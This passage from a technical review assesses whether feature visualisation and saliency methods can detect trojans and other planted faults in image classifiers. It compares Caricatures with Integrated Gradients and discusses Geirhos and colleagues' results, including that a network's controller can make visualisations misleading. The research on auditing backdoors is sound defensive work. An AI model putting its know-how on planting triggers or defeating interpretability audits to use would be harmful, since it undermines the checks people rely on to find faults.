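| Real photographs, a mixture of real and synthetic, or photographs blurred outside the most important area | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images raised accuracy by seven or eight points compared with no examples, but they had no significant advantage over the alternatives. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or understanding doesn't explain the modest results. A rule that ignored the examples and always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%.

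Accuracy also varied widely between parts of the network. The examples for some parts shared an obvious feature, such as a yellow and black pattern, but accuracy for most parts was close to chance or just above it. A developer who looks at a few clear visualisations could easily overestimate how much the rest will explain.

The 60% score without examples shows why a test like this needs a control group. People can often guess which part of a photograph matters, and without that group someone might have credited the synthetic images with the full 17 or 18 points above chance. The trojan surveys had no comparable group, and their judges might have favoured some options regardless of what the pictures showed.

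### Distinguishing faulty models from normal ones

Of these studies, only *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compares feature visualisation on trojans and on other faults within the same experiment. Denain and Steinhardt trained or collected 24 ResNet50 models with known abnormalities and tested whether their visualisations differed from those of 12 normal models. The training of the normal models differed only in the random starting point.

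The feature visualisation method in this test was Caricatures, which begins with a photograph x and constructs another image x' that excites a layer of the network in a similar way. It solves

maximise over x': a(x') · a(x)

where a gives the activations of the chosen layer. The dot product is large when the synthetic image strongly excites the same neurons as the photograph. If a network ignores a dog's fur and responds only to its face, the caricature should exaggerate the face. The researchers made caricatures for seven layers with Lucent, the library that Casper and colleagues later used.

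No people judged the images. A program measured how different two visualisations looked, using a distance d that agrees fairly well with human perception. For each photograph, a model's anomaly score was

(average d between its visualisation and the normal ones) / (average d between pairs of normal ones)

If a model's caricature is at an average distance of 0.6 from those of the normal models, and these are 0.5 apart on average, the score is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 photographs and flagged a model if its average exceeded that of every normal model. A thirteenth normal model would have about a one in thirteen chance of being flagged by luck.

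The table compares Caricatures with Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that adds up the network's derivatives as a baseline image gradually turns into the photograph.

| How training differed | Models | Flagged by Caricatures | Flagged by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial examples included | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Images repainted in other styles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
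| Trojan inserted | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Class number printed on some or all images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class left out | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three changes affect how a model handles almost every image, and most models with these changes were noticeably less accurate. The other four are closer to the faults that ordinary testing misses. Caricatures flagged all the trojaned models but only one of the eight models with other subtle faults. Testing the method on trojans alone would have made it look much better than it is.

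Integrated Gradients did almost the reverse, flagging every model trained with printed class numbers and only one model with a trojan. So trojans aren't the easiest faults for every method to detect. The ranking of two methods can depend on the kind of fault, which is a problem for any benchmark that contains only one kind.

Some of the failures are unsurprising, because a model trained without images of Welsh springer spaniels may process all other images normally, and 50 photographs picked at random from 1,000 classes have only about a 5% chance of including that breed. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class barely changes what the network learns, because classes share most of their features.

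They also gave the methods the relevant images, such as photographs from the missing class, and checked whether those images received higher anomaly scores than ordinary ones. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. For the missing classes, Caricatures scored between 32% and 67% depending on the layer and class, so the absence of spaniels from the original sample can't be the whole explanation. For the trojans, Caricatures scored between 37% and 93%, while all four saliency methods scored at least 94%, though they had the advantage of images that already contained the trigger.

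Flagging a trojaned model is also a lower standard than recovering its trigger. The detection test used photographs without triggers, and a trojaned model's caricature can differ from a normal model's without showing what the trigger looks like. Half of the trojans came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, around a thousand times the rate for the patch trojans in the 2023 surveys. Denain and Steinhardt say that because they designed the tests to be easy, passing them proves little, while failing them is strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough.

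### How networks process synthetic images

A synthetic image can produce the right output for reasons that have little to do with how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in Inception V1. They visualised the output for each class, fed the resulting image back into the network, and compared its activations at each layer with those of real photographs from the class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons are relatively active for both images.

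Two photographs of cats don't produce identical activations either, so the researchers put the result on a scale:

(s_visualisation − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_visualisation is the average similarity between a visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of one class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means a visualisation of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

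Scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. The earliest layers detect simple features, such as edges and colours, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in these. But the mismatch continued into layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

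This is a serious objection to using feature visualisation to explain normal behaviour, but it applies less clearly to trojans. A perfect picture of a smiley for the "bullfrog" output should activate the network differently from a photograph of a frog, so it would score poorly on this test because it had found the trigger. For a trojaned network, it would be better to compare the synthesised image with photographs that contain the trigger, which researchers could easily do when they have the inserted trigger. They could then check whether a synthesised smiley activates the same neurons as the planted one or produces the target class through different neurons.

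The 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues matches a synthetic image's internal activations to those of real photographs, so it should do better on the Geirhos test almost by design. A better score therefore wouldn't show that it is better at finding faults.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what any visualisation of this type can guarantee. Treat an output as a function f of the image, and suppose that visualisation works perfectly. It then reveals the image with the highest value, the image with the lowest, and the two values, f_max and f_min. Someone who knows only this can guess that every other image lies halfway between them, and the error will never exceed

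(f_max − f_min) / 2

For an output between 0 and 1, that is a guess of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.5. By the theorem, no rule based on the same information can guarantee a smaller maximum error for functions as general as neural networks. No such rule can even reliably tell whether the output for a new image is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

Two networks could have the same picture of a frog as their best "bullfrog" image, even if only one has a trojan that makes it also respond to smileys. An investigator couldn't tell from the frog which network they had, so a visualisation that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is sound. However, the theorem covers the worst case, and people in the Borowski experiment did far better than guessing, so visualisations of real networks can be informative, though without a guarantee.

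Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing how it classifies ordinary photographs.

### Do inserted faults represent real ones?

Casper and colleagues say trojan recovery is one way to gather evidence about a tool's usefulness, but neither a perfect nor a sufficient measure of it. They cite research by Alaa Khaddaj and others as evidence that planted associations are unusually strong. On the sceptical view, finding such an association therefore proves little about a tool, but missing one counts heavily against it, because a tool that can't find an obvious fault won't find a subtle one. Denain and Steinhardt reason in the same way about their own tests. Casper and colleagues accept the concern about success but doubt that failure on one benchmark is strong evidence that a tool has no value.

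The evidence on success rates supports the sceptics. Caricatures flagged every trojaned model but missed most of the other subtle faults. In the ordinary network, only 19% of SNAFUE attacks produced a natural patch that worked at least half the time, and those attacks were between similar classes. Patch trojans worked 95% of the time on average. The contrast is smaller for natural-object trojans, which worked 37% of the time, though people recognised them more often than patch trojans.

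Failure to recover a trigger is weaker evidence against a visualisation method than sceptics suggest. Fourier visualisations of inner neurons did no better than guessing in the trojan surveys, but in the Borowski experiment, people using a closely related method correctly predicted the behaviour of inner feature maps 82% of the time. These results don't conflict, because the networks and tasks were different. They show that a method can be useless for finding a planted trigger and still convey something true about a network.

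Judges who saw SNAFUE's pictures recognised the style triggers only 10% of the time, slightly below chance. In the ordinary ResNet18, however, SNAFUE found that objects with parallel lines could make the network classify images as spatulas. This fault involves a pattern more than an object, so SNAFUE's failure on whole-image styles did not mean that it would miss every fault involving a visual pattern.

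The two tasks also have different conditions for success. In the surveys, a method had to lead people to one particular feature, and exposing any other real weakness counted as a failure. Other inputs can often produce the same wrong answer as the trigger, so some of the pictures that judges couldn't interpret may have shown real weaknesses. A developer debugging an ordinary model can count any serious fault as a success, which makes that task easier in one respect, even though each fault may be weaker and harder to distinguish from a legitimate feature.

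A direct test would run the same methods on inserted trojans and on natural faults that researchers had already documented by other means, then compare the rankings. With the nine methods from 2023, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The natural faults should include backgrounds and textures as well as objects, and judges should see a mixture of real faults and legitimate features, because telling them apart is a large part of the work on an ordinary model. Developers could use trojan benchmarks to choose tools for models that nobody had tampered with if the methods that did well on trojans also did well on these faults, but the benchmarks would be little help if the rankings were unrelated.
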